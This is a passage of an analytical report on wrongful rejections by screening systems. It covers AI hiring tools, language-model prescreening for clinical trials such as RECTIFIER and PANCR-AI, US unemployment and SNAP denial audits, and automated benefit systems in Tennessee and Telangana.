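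Candidates and employers may soon both use software in screening. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) simulated a candidate's AI agent talking to an employer's, and compared the results with those from a model that read each CV once. The two methods let through similar numbers of applications, but not the same ones, and some of the choices changed when the process was repeated. An employer that switched methods and checked only its pass rate would miss these differences. The test involved no real candidates, so it does not show which method chose better.

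*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI evaluators prefer some models' writing regardless of the candidate's quality. Two equally good applicants could then get different results because they used different writing tools.

### Miss rates

None of these studies cites a miss rate published by an employer or a vendor. Castleman and colleagues write that it is unclear whether AI companies offer any guarantee of validity that an outsider could verify, and that customers cannot properly judge a tool's reliability. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* accepts companies' own publications as evidence of how a product is designed, but not as independent evidence that it works. The closest figure to a miss rate for a real employer concerns human screening. It is a rough calculation from *Hiring as Exploration* that recruiters at one large company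 let through at most 31% of the people the company would have hired.

Some employers may already have data they could use to start checking for wrongful rejections, if their managers have overruled the software and hired people it did not recommend. As in the earlier example of overruled rejections, the results for those hires could show that a screener is too strict, but not how many suitable people it misses.

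## Do AI tools that look for clinical trial patients miss eligible people?

AI tools miss some eligible patients, and so do the study staff who otherwise do the screening. Researchers can measure these errors more directly than in hiring, because an expert can check most rejections against the medical record. In most of the tests described below, language models let through 82% to 92% of eligible patients, though an older model did much worse. Study staff did about as well as the software in one comparison and far worse in another.

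Trial recruitment misses many eligible patients, with or without software. According to *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, a 2024 abstract, 70% of cancer patients who meet a trial's criteria are not invited to take part.

### From the database to the phone call

Prescreening, the search for trial participants, narrows down a hospital's patients in stages. COPILOT-HF, a heart failure trial at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, is a well-documented example. It compares two ways of managing patients' medication remotely.

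The search starts with a database query. Blood's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials* lists the requirements. Patients had to speak English or Spanish and have a documented diagnosis of heart failure, a measurement from the past 24 months of how well the heart pumps, and a visit to one of the group's doctors in the same period.

Next, staff read the doctors' notes for whatever the database lacks. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance* (Unlu, Shin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database could reliably settle only 10 of the trial's 23 criteria. Staff needed the notes for the other 13, such as whether a patient had symptoms of heart failure or was having chemotherapy. The average patient had 120 notes from the past two years. Staff stopped reading as soon as they found one reason to exclude someone, so a single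 mistake could end that patient's review.

If software reads the notes, staff check the charts it has marked as possible matches. Someone phones the remaining patients, and those who are interested can consent to join. A clinician also reviews each patient before enrolment.

At every stage, people review only the patients who have not yet been excluded. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Screens Heart Failure Patients for Clinical Trial Eligibility* recommends that trials using AI keep the usual final check, in which a clinician reviews the patients deemed eligible. This check catches wrongful acceptances but misses eligible patients whom the query or the software has already excluded.

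The hospital group's own tool, RECTIFIER, uses the language model GPT-4 to read the notes. It cuts them into passages, finds the three closest in meaning to each eligibility question, and has GPT-4 answer yes or no from those three. This is much cheaper than giving the model every note, but if the decisive sentence is in another passage, GPT-4 never receives it. Unlu and colleagues found that very short passages often left out crucial information, such as a valve replacement, so they chose longer ones.

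### What the randomised trial of RECTIFIER found

The researchers later tested RECTIFIER while COPILOT-HF was recruiting, randomly assigning 4,476 patients to AI-assisted or manual screening. The callers did not know which method had selected a patient, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. The results appeared in JAMA in 2025.

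| | AI-assisted screening | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Eligible, according to the screening | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

As in the experiment with AI interviewers, random assignment makes it possible to estimate how many eligible patients manual screening missed, although nobody went back to look for them. If at least 20.4% of the manual group was eligible, as in the AI group, then at least about 456 patients were eligible. Staff found 284 of them, so they missed at least about 170, and manual screening had a sensitivity of at most 62%. Allowing for chance differences between the groups, the shortfall is between about 120 and 220 patients. Similar shares of the patients found eligible enrolled in both groups, which suggests that the extra patients found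 with AI were not much less suitable or less willing to take part.

However, either method may have missed eligible patients because staff ran out of time to read their charts, rather than because it misjudged them. Both methods had a set period and the same number of staff hours each week, and the trial's main outcome was how quickly patients were confirmed as eligible, according to HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025).

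Blood's breakdown of the results by sex supports the same conclusion. It gives an eligibility rate of about 21% for both men and women under both methods. For manual screening, this cannot be a share of all 2,234 patients, because the overall rate was 12.7%. If it is a share of the patients whose screening was complete, staff screened about 1,300 charts by hand and nearly all of the charts in the AI group. On that reading, the two methods found eligible patients at almost the same rate per chart, and most of the 170 were in charts that nobody had reached. The hospital could then have found many of them by hiring more staff. The software's speed still matters, because patients whose charts stay unread get no phone call, but the trial provides little evidence that the software judged charts better than staff did.

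The trial also cannot show how many eligible patients RECTIFIER missed. Staff reviewed only the charts it had passed, so any eligible patient it rejected was recorded as ineligible. The trial would have reported 458 eligible patients whether the tool passed 92% of eligible patients and missed about 38, or passed 74% and missed about 160.

### RECTIFIER's own miss rate

Those two percentages come from the earlier study by Unlu and colleagues, which did check the rejections. An expert clinician answered the eligibility questions for every patient without seeing the other answers. Of the 1,509 patients with enough information to classify, 1,162 were eligible and 347 were not. The researchers tested RECTIFIER both by asking GPT-4 each of the 13 questions separately and by combining the questions into two prompts to save money. The patient counts in the table were calculated from the published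 percentages.

| | Study staff | RECTIFIER, separate questions | RECTIFIER, combined questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.1% | 92.3% | 73.7% |
| Eligible patients missed | about 115 | about 90 | about 306 |
| Ineligible patients let through | about 57 | about 21 | about 77 |
| AI cost per patient | none | 10 cents | 2 cents |

When it handled each question separately, RECTIFIER missed slightly fewer eligible patients than the staff did and let through far fewer ineligible ones. Combining the questions would have saved about $120 across the 1,509 patients, but RECTIFIER would have missed about 216 more eligible people.

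Small errors on individual questions add up because an eligible patient has to pass every one. If a model is right 99.4% of the time on each of 13 questions, and its errors are independent, it would pass about 92.5% of eligible patients. With 30 questions, it would pass only about 83%.

Some errors start in the doctor's notes. In one case, a doctor had ruled out heart failure in a woman with obesity based only on a normal blood test, which is not enough to rule it out in people with obesity. The staff followed the doctor's note, but RECTIFIER answered that she did have heart failure. The researchers agreed with RECTIFIER, though they could not tell how GPT-4 had reached its answer.

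The 92.3% sensitivity applies only to reading the notes of people who had already passed the database query. If the query had missed a tenth of the eligible patients, the combined sensitivity of the two stages would be 83%. Eligible patients also made up 77% of this test group but only about a fifth of the patients in the randomised trial. The groups clearly differed, so the tool's sensitivity may have differed between them.

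### Why the miss rates are so imprecise

Most other studies include far fewer eligible patients. In *Translating evidence into practice*, Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) adapted TrialGPT, an open-source program that matches patients to trials, for a hospital system in San Antonio, Texas. They replaced its commercial language model with Mistral 7B, a small model that could run on the institution's own computers, and used the adapted program to look for participants in one trial.

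Experts reviewed all 149 patients and judged 11 of them eligible. The program found 9 of the 11, a sensitivity of 81.8%. Because so few patients were eligible, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 52% to 95%, so the program might miss anywhere from 5% to 48% of eligible patients.

The researchers also compared the program with a study coordinator, who reviewed 55 patients whom the program had scored between 1 and 3, with 2 or more counting as a match. The coordinator found 4 of the 11 eligible patients, a sensitivity of 36.4% (interval 15% to 65%). Choosing patients by the program's own score could have removed eligible people whom it had badly underrated, but the expert review of all 149 patients shows that all 11 eligible ones were among the 55. However, this was one coordinator screening for one trial, and Syed and colleagues note that manual reviewers tended to exclude borderline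 cases.

Both patients the program missed scored about 1.7, just under the threshold of 2. Lowering the threshold to 1.7 would have caught them, but a threshold chosen after seeing the misses will perform better on these patients than on new ones. A more cautious option would be for staff to read every chart that scored 1 or more, which would add 43 charts to the 12 the program had passed. At the coordinator's reported 20 minutes per chart, finding the two missed patients would take about 14 more hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss an eligible patient compared with reviewing an ineligible one, as in the threshold rule for hiring.

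*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (Claessens, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes PANCR-AI, a French study that matched 85 patients with the trials open when doctors discussed their cases, producing 341 patient-trial pairs. Two oncologists judged each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. Mistral 7B, the smallest model, had a sensitivity of 92.2%, compared with 83.9% for GPT-4.5 and 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sensitivity alone doesn't show which model screens best, because a model that accepted every pair would have a sensitivity of 100%. The 341 pairs also contain less information than 341 separate patients would, since an unusual report could cause errors for the same person in several trials.

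The models disagreed with the oncologists more often on longer criteria. This may be because long criteria often contain several conditions and exceptions, but the study did not test that. The oncologists took 44.7 hours to complete the whole task, and the models took about 3.

*Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* (Krückel, Fasching and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4.0 on 124 breast cases at a German hospital, using six invented trials. Two patients were eligible for the first trial. ChatGPT missed both, a sensitivity of 0% (interval 0% to 84%), while two specialists found both, a sensitivity of 100% (interval 16% to 100%). Across all six trials, ChatGPT found 7 of 20 possible matches, which is poor even allowing for the small numbers. The doctors missed patients too, but between them, the four found 18 of the 19 eligible people. Today's models are much stronger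 than ChatGPT-4.0, so the study is mainly useful for showing how imprecise an estimate based on two patients is.

To estimate a sensitivity of about 82% to within 5 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 230 eligible patients. If eligible patients were as rare as in San Antonio, experts would have to review about 3,100 charts, which would take over 1,000 hours at 20 minutes per chart. Combining studies also narrows the interval. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* found a pooled sensitivity of 80%, with an interval from 76% to 84%, for AI tools that identify eligibility criteria in patients' records. That figure is an average over different tools and tasks, so a hospital cannot assume that its own tool matches it.

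### Thin records and other languages

A patient who seldom sees a doctor, or sees doctors in several places, has a thin record, so the screening result depends on how the tool handles missing information. If a trial excludes people on chemotherapy and the notes don't mention it, a tool will probably treat the patient as not having any, which counts in the patient's favour. If the notes don't mention symptoms that the trial requires, the same approach leads to a rejection. Thin records should therefore cause wrongful rejections mainly through inclusion criteria, which patients have to meet, and wrongful acceptances mainly through exclusion criteria.

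In PANCR-AI, Claessens and colleagues told both the oncologists and the models to count missing information in the patient's favour, to avoid missing eligible people. A stricter rule would have produced more rejections from the same reports. They also excluded 46 of the 141 patients they first identified because the necessary data were missing, so their sensitivity figures leave out the patients with the largest gaps.

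Some newer tools show how they handle missing information. VERDICT, described in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), uses a language model to extract facts from a patient's record and a separate logic program to decide eligibility. VERDICT labels each criterion as observed in the record, filled in under a stated policy, or unresolved. For unresolved criteria, the logic program looks for values that would make the patient eligible, and the tool lists them as assumptions that a clinician can check. A hospital can choose its own policy on missing data and apply it to every patient, but the language model can still misread the record.

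*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a system for early-stage cancer trials, designed to resolve missing or uncertain information during prescreening so that cases do not wait for a later manual review. Kern tested it on synthetic cases, and the VERDICT researchers also used patient descriptions written for research instead of real records. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) found that most models in this field learn from synthetic, simplified or abridged data, which lack the length and disorder of real records.

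Little evidence shows whether miss rates differ between groups of patients. Unlu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could make more errors for medically underserved people, but they did not investigate this. In the randomised trial, Blood reports that AI-assisted screening found 18.3% of Hispanic patients eligible, compared with 9.4% under manual screening. The rates for Black patients were 17.1% and 14.3%, and for White patients 22.4% and 21.6%. All of these differences could be due to chance. Mass General Brigham reports no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity among the people who enrolled, but only 54 people did. About 3 of them would have been Black if Black patients had enrolled in proportion to their numbers.

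Like the selection rates in the pymetrics study, these figures are not miss rates. To measure miss rates, experts would have to review rejected patients from each group.

The effect of language is even less studied. The VERDICT tests used only English. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) also tested only in English, and it calls for tests on multilingual records before hospitals use such a system. The French study shows that models can screen patients outside English-speaking countries, but it did not compare languages.

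### When the criteria are the problem

A tool's miss rate does not include people excluded by the trial's own criteria. COPILOT-HF, for example, did not admit patients who spoke only Portuguese, so rejecting them was correct under its criteria. The language rule may have a practical reason, since the trial involves remote care, but it still keeps out people who might have benefited.

The right fix depends on whether the tool misses eligible patients or the trial's criteria exclude people who could safely take part. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's patients meet every criterion for a trial, and a tool with a sensitivity of 90% finds 90 of them. Another 60 could safely take part but fail a strict limit on kidney function. A perfect tool would find 10 more patients, while relaxing the limit would add 54 with the existing tool, since it would find 90% of the 60.

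Trial Pathfinder, a 2021 project led by Stanford researchers, used the health records of lung cancer patients to imitate completed trials under looser eligibility rules. The researchers found that many common exclusions, including some based on laboratory results, made little difference to the estimated benefit of treatment. Health records can mislead about treatment effects because doctors do not assign treatments at random. Such a finding is therefore a reason to reconsider a rule, but it does not prove that dropping the rule is safe.

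Overly restrictive eligibility criteria are one cause of persistently slow enrolment, according to a 30-year analysis of trials at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026). Screening software could help identify such criteria. VERDICT, for example, reports the smallest set of changes that would make a rejected patient eligible. By counting the patients who failed only one criterion, trial designers could see which criteria excluded the most people and ask whether each was necessary.

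### Do hospitals check the patients their tools exclude?

Hospitals are already using these tools, but published accounts of their use contain little information about excluded patients. MDLinx's *Inside the shift* reports that Mount Sinai in New York uses PRISM to screen cancer patients across several hospitals. It also reports that MSK-MATCH, a system at Memorial Sloan Kettering, classified patients' eligibility with 98.7% accuracy in a study of past breast cancer trials. When few patients are eligible, a tool can be highly accurate and still miss many of those who are. In San Antonio, a program that rejected all 149 patients would have been 93% accurate while missing every eligible patient.

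In *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) rate patient matching as one of the better-supported uses of AI in running trials. But they note that most evaluations used past records or simulated screening, so there is little evidence from live trials.

Staff can avoid unchecked rejections by reading every chart with the AI's help. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomised test of this approach on the records of 355 people with lung or colorectal cancer. Staff were right 76.5% of the time with AI and 71.1% without it, but they took over 37 minutes per chart either way. RECTIFIER saved time because staff did not have to read the charts it rejected, but this also meant that nobody noticed the eligible patients it missed.

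Rereading a random sample of the rejections would take much less work. *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, a review of medical literature, used this check on research papers. AI-assisted screening had excluded 339 papers, and the reviewers reread 100 of them, chosen at random. Two had been wrongly excluded, which suggests about 7 among the 339, with an interval of 1 to 24. This 2% is the error rate among rejections, although the review calls it a miss rate. The reviewers also excluded one of the two papers on the second reading, and recognised the mistake only when they looked at it again.

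## What is known about wrongful denials of public benefits?

In the United States, investigators recheck a random sample of refused unemployment claims every week, and in recent years roughly one refusal in nine was improper. A similar check on food assistance gives a figure of about 44%, but that combines wrong decisions with faulty letters and missed deadlines. Staff and software share the work in both programs, so neither check gives an error rate for software alone. Evidence about particular automated systems comes mainly from lawsuits, including one over Medicaid in Tennessee and one over food rations in Telangana, India.

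### Rechecking refused unemployment claims

Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job through no fault of their own. State agencies run it under federal oversight and deny claims for three kinds of reasons. A monetary denial means the claimant did not earn enough before losing the job. A separation denial concerns how the job ended, for example because the claimant resigned without good cause or the employer dismissed them for misconduct. A nonseparation denial concerns what happened afterwards, such as a failure to look for work or to report other income.

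The Denied Claims Accuracy programme has checked all three kinds of refusal since 2001. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state draws a random sample of its refusals every week, totalling 150 of each kind per year. State investigators who are independent of the original decision verify the facts in the file, obtain any missing information and question claimants, employers and others. They then decide whether the refusal was right under the state's law. In the 2024 cycle they completed about 23,000 investigations.

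Agencies denied about 1.43 million unemployment claims on monetary grounds in the 2023 cycle, and an estimated 11.26% of those denials, or 161,000, were improper, according to figures in *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a guide from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights advocacy group. The rate was 8.54% in 2022. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) reports that 12.4% of separation denials and 11.6% of nonseparation denials were improper in 2022. The rate for separation denials had risen from 7.6% in 2002.

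The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary* for 2020 shows in more detail what happened after investigators found an error. It covers July 2019 to March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the checks.

| 2020 reporting year | Monetary | Separation | Nonseparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the population sampled | 547,920 | 972,218 | 1,796,096 |
| Improper | 17.7% | 10.3% | 13.1% |
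| Improper, and the agency acted to pay | 14.0% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Improper, but no payment was due | 2.1% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Improper, but state law barred a correction | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Improper, and not already put right by the agency or on appeal | 14.2% | 7.1% | 9.4% |

Across the three kinds, that makes about 432,000 improper refusals out of 3.3 million, or 13%. These figures are for decisions rather than people, because an agency can refuse the same claimant more than once.

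Agencies or appeal bodies had corrected only about 27% of the improper refusals by the time the investigators finished. Some of the others may have been overturned on appeal later, but most of the errors were still uncorrected when an investigator happened to select the case. About 57,000 could not be corrected, mostly because too much time had passed for the state to reopen the decision.

### What "improper" means here

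An investigator checks only the issue on which the agency refused the claim. If an agency refuses someone for resigning, and the investigator finds that the employer laid them off, the refusal counts as improper even if the claimant had also earned too little to qualify. This is one reason the table has a row for improper refusals where no payment was due. Without those cases, the share of refusals that wrongly withheld money falls from 13% to about 10%.

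However, the same row includes claimants who never filed a claim for the weeks in question. Claimants generally have to certify their eligibility for each week, and someone who has just been refused may see little point in continuing. Some of these claimants presumably would have been paid if the agency had initially decided correctly. The share of refusals that cost an eligible person money was therefore probably between 10% and 13%, assuming the investigators judged the cases correctly.

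Investigators may have missed some errors. In the 2024 cycle, they completed 56% of investigations of monetary denials, 50% of separation denials and 41% of nonseparation denials without interviewing the claimant, compared with 19% for paid claims. Wage records can settle many monetary cases without an interview. But when the dispute is about why somebody left a job and only the employer has given an account, an investigator is more likely to agree with the denial.

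All of these are error rates among rejections. For separation issues, the published figures also allow a rough estimate of the miss rate. In the 2020 reporting year, agencies completed almost 2.2 million separation investigations, refusing benefits in 1.04 million and deciding about 1.16 million in the claimant's favour. If 10.25% of the refusals were improper, about 107,000 claimants lost on this issue when they should have won. If every favourable decision was correct, that is 107,000 of the 1.27 million claimants who should have won, a miss rate of about 8%. The rate was higher if some favourable decisions were wrong. Most claims never raise a separation issue because the employer had no more work, so this kind of error affected a much smaller share of all eligible claimants.

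The national rates are fairly precise, but the rates for individual states are not. If a state's true rate is 12%, a sample of 150 cases could easily give a rate anywhere from 7% to 17%. The Department also cautions against comparing states, because their laws differ and complicated rules produce more errors.

### Correct arithmetic on the wrong wages

In unemployment insurance, monetary denials most closely resemble the rule filters described earlier. The agency adds up the claimant's wages over a set period and denies the claim if the total is below a minimum. Both steps are simple, but more than one in ten of these denials was wrong in 2023. Many of the errors come from the data and from steps that agencies skip.

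The standard period, called the base period, is the first four of the last five completed quarters. For someone who applies in November 2026, it runs from July 2025 to June 2026. A person who earned most of their wages in the summer of 2026 could fail that test. As of 2023, 39 states also had an alternative base period, which usually covers the last four completed quarters, here October 2025 to September 2026. The same person might qualify under the alternative period, but only if the agency applies it. In 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, only an estimated 43% of the people refused on monetary grounds in those states received a decision on the alternative period. The figure was 39% in the later report that O'Rourke quotes.

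Wrongful denials can also result from errors in wage records. Employers report wages each quarter, but their reports leave out workers they have wrongly classified as independent contractors. O'Rourke compares two states with high improper denial rates in 2023, Georgia at 34.8% and California at 25.6%. Incorrect wages accounted for 98% of the errors in Georgia's monetary denials. In a separate sample of claims that Georgia had paid, the recorded wages were right only half the time. Replacing staff with software would help someone whose employer never reported their wages only if the software could find the missing wages.

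In California, investigators found errors in 97% of monetary denials. Nearly three quarters of these errors were in how the agency had handled the alternative base period, and the denial was still correct. The agency may not have given a claimant the second test required by law, but the claimant would have failed it anyway. The 97% figure is therefore almost four times the rate of wrongful denials.

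The U.S. Department of Labor attributed only 18% of improper monetary denials, 36% of improper separation denials and 29% of improper nonseparation denials to the state agency alone. According to the department, states often hold claimants responsible for a wrong monetary denial because the state sent them a notice listing the wages it had used and asking them to report mistakes. So if an employer underreports someone's wages and the person doesn't notice, the error can count as the claimant's.

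### The food assistance error rate

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly known as food stamps, helps people on low incomes buy food. States decide who qualifies, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) supervises them. Reviewers check a sample of cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits. The case and procedural error rate is the share of those cases with an error in the decision or the procedure. The national rate was 43.81% in fiscal 2024, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). State rates ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia.

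The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the overall error rate for fiscal 2023, which was 44.5%. A case counts as an error if the state did anything wrong in handling it, even if the decision was right.

| Fault | Share, fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|
| The decision itself was inaccurate | 17% |
| The notice to the household was inaccurate | 18% |
| The notice was not specific, clear or understandable | 15% |
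| The notice lacked required language | 4% |
| The state made a mistake in requesting verification | 17% |
| The state made a mistake in the notice of a missed interview | 17% |
| The state made a mistake in requesting contact | 16% |
| The state acted late | 13% |
| The state acted too early | 3% |
| The state sent no notice | 7% |
| The state sent the notice late | 4% |

One case can have several faults, so the rows add up to much more than 44.5%. The 17% in the first row is the closest figure to a wrongful denial rate. In more than 60% of the cases counted as errors, reviewers did not find the decision inaccurate. Even the 17% may include some households that were ineligible for a reason other than the one the state gave, as happens in unemployment insurance.

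The remaining faults can still cause a household to lose its benefits. If a state asks for the wrong document, the household may fail to prove its income, and the resulting refusal can look accurate. A household that gets no notice may miss the chance to object. But the overall rate counts a letter that lacks a required sentence the same as cutting off an eligible family, which is a much more serious failing.

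The Food Research & Action Center (FRAC, 2026), which campaigns against hunger, nevertheless treats the overall rate as a rate of wrongful denial. It notes that the rate is above 50% in 14 states and concludes that over half of eligible applicants and participants there have been wrongfully refused or cut off. USDA's definition doesn't support that conclusion. The rate includes procedural faults, and it is a share of rejections, not of all eligible households, so it leaves out those that receive their benefits normally.

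FRAC makes a better point about errors that the rate leaves out. Applicants normally have to complete an interview, and many cannot reach a caseworker by phone. The state then refuses them for not completing the interview, and reviewers classify the refusal as proper. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that generally argues for wider access to benefits, reports in *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* that one in three applicants are refused because they did not complete the process, not because they were found ineligible. Some of those applicants would have been ineligible, and others may have found work and lost interest. But nobody finished assessing them, so the number who qualified is unknown and could be larger than the number of inaccurate decisions that reviewers record.

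The trend is also hard to interpret. The overall rate rose from 23% in fiscal 2016 to 44% in 2022 and then levelled off. Provisional state-reported figures in the North Carolina health department's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2025) suggest a fall to about 39% in fiscal 2025. Without the first row of the table for every year, it is unclear whether decisions got worse before 2022 or mainly the paperwork did.

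### Who pays for which error

The threshold rule predicts that agencies penalized only for overpayments will refuse too many people. SNAP will soon provide a large test of this prediction.

Until now, the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits and states have paid part of the administrative costs. From October 2027, the start of fiscal 2028, most states will have to pay part of the benefits too. Each state's share will depend on its payment error rate, which measures overpayments and underpayments to households receiving benefits. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026), published by the same think tank, lists the share for each range of error rates.

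| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States in this band on fiscal 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | 0% at first, because of a delay | 6 |

States would owe roughly $9 billion in total in the first year. A state can use its fiscal 2026 payment error rate instead if that is lower. Wrongful denials do not count towards this rate.

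A hypothetical state pays out $1 billion a year in benefits, $102 million of it in error. Its error rate is 10.2%, so it owes 15% of the cost, or $150 million. One group of households, whose irregular working hours make the right benefit hard to calculate, receives $50 million, $10 million of it in error. If the state demands so much paperwork that the whole group drops out, it pays out $950 million, with $92 million in error. The error rate falls to 9.7%, and the state owes 10% of the cost, or $95 million. It saves $55 million, even if every household that dropped out was eligible.

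This case is plausible because most overpayments go to households that qualify but receive the wrong amount, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum. By refusing such a household, the state removes a payment error from its record but creates a wrongful denial. The state could also get below 10% by calculating benefits more accurately, which would harm nobody. But that takes trained staff and better computer systems, and new caseworkers often need a year or more to become proficient.

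The government sees the change as a correction for overpayment. USDA's (2026) announcement of the fiscal 2025 rates puts the national payment error rate at 10.62%, well above the 6% threshold set by Congress, and describes the $10.1 billion of improper payments as evidence of waste and poor accountability in the states. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026) examines the administration's claim that the programme is rife with fraud and waste. It is reasonable to argue that a state that pays none of the benefits has too little reason to avoid overpaying them. However, about an eighth of the $10.1 billion is underpayments, money that eligible households should have received and didn't. The new rule also raises the cost to a state of a wrongful acceptance but leaves the cost of a wrongful refusal close to zero.

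The imbalance used to be smaller. FRAC notes that USDA paid bonuses to states that performed well, including those with few case and procedural errors, until Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. States whose case and procedural error rate is above the national average still have to submit a plan for improvement. Unemployment insurance has a milder version of this imbalance. The U.S. Department of Labor's state scorecards set a 10% limit for improper payments but no limit for improper denials. They do include minimum standards for how well agencies investigate separation and nonseparation issues, which should protect claimants to some extent.

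### Are states refusing more eligible people?

More than 4.5 million people have left SNAP since the law introducing cost-sharing passed in July 2025, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum. FRAC reports that Arizona's caseload halved between January 2025 and February 2026 and that Georgia's fell by more than half a million people. It attributes these declines to states refusing eligible people or pushing them away, not to a drop in need. It says some states now demand more documents, renew benefits for shorter periods and no longer accept applicants' own statements as proof.

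That explanation is plausible and consistent with the incentive, but the caseload figures are not enough to establish it. The same law cut the programme in other ways, so some of the people who left no longer qualify, and others will have found better-paid work. Using data from 19 states, Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that more than 1.5 million of those who left were children. Because the law did not directly target children, they argue that many eligible people must be losing benefits. The figure for children is stronger evidence than the total, though children also leave when a parent gets a raise or stops applying.

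If states had kept payment errors low by turning away doubtful cases, the states with the fewest payment errors should have had the most errors in their denials. The table compares past results from five states.

| State | Payment error rate, fiscal 2025 | Case and procedural error rate, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| Utah | 5.5% | 67.2% |
| Wisconsin | 5.7% | 18.1% |
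| Oregon | 14.1% | 28.9% |
| Georgia | 15.2% | 82.3% |

States with low payment error rates generally had lower case and procedural error rates too, though Utah was an exception. The case and procedural error rate averaged 30% in the nine states with payment error rates below 6%, compared with 55% in the District of Columbia and the six states with the highest payment error rates. Well-run agencies apparently made fewer errors of both kinds. The comparison uses data from different years, almost all from before the new law, and the case and procedural error rate includes many procedural faults. It suggests that a state can reduce payment errors without refusing eligible people, but not that states will do it that way when pressed to cut errors within a year.

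The accuracy of decisions in fiscal 2026, the first full year after the law passed, would be much more informative than the caseload. But it would still exclude people who gave up during the application, and the new document requirements will probably lead more people to give up.

### Tennessee's Medicaid system

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, introduced a new computer system in 2019 to decide who was eligible. Deloitte and other contractors built it for more than $400 million. Adults and children who had lost coverage or failed to get it sued the state in 2020. Federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled in their favour in *A.M.C. v. Smith* in August 2024. Todd Feathers described the ruling for Gizmodo that month in *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People's Medicaid Benefits*.

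The system was a rule filter, meant to collect facts about each person's income, household and health and apply the eligibility rules to them. According to the ruling, it often failed to load the right data, put people in the wrong households and reached incorrect decisions about who qualified. Medicaid's income limits rise with household size, so if a system records a mother of two as living alone, it compares her wages with the limit for one person instead of three. It can then refuse her even though she qualifies and it applied every rule correctly.

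These errors became known because the people affected found lawyers, who obtained the state's records and could compare its decisions with the facts. Judge Crenshaw wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get coverage they are entitled to. The court found that the state had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the law against disability discrimination.

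The case shows that the system wrongly refused people and gives some of the reasons, but it cannot provide an error rate. Plaintiffs are people who suspected a mistake, pursued it persistently and reached a lawyer with time to help, so they are not a random sample of those refused. In a programme the size of TennCare, thousands of wrongful refusals could be a small or a large share of all refusals. A ruling that the state broke the law also does not identify everyone else who lost coverage through the same faults. To find them, someone would have to search the files for the errors that the lawsuit exposed.

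### Telangana's ration cards

A court ordered officials in the Indian state of Telangana to re-examine the files. The state issues food security cards that entitle poor households to subsidised grain, and since 2016 it has used a system called Samagra Vedika to check whether cardholders qualify. Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi investigated the results for Al Jazeera in *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024).

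Samagra Vedika combines records from many government databases, such as those for vehicles and property, to build a profile of each household. The databases have no reliable common identifier, so software uses details such as names and addresses to infer whether two records belong to the same person, a process called entity resolution. If a cardholder appears to own a car, the system marks the household as too well off for subsidised food.

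Many people in Telangana have similar names, and addresses are often incomplete. The journalists describe Bismillah Bee, whose family lost its card because the system listed her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, as a car owner. The car belonged to another man, Syed Hyder Ali. The system applied a clear rule against car owners to the wrong man, which is the same kind of failure as Tennessee's household errors.

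Matching software that demands a nearly exact match will miss some car owners who spelled their names differently on two forms, while software that accepts loose matches will assign cars to people who have never owned one. A state that wants to remove ineligible households will prefer looser matching, which harms people with common names and poor records.

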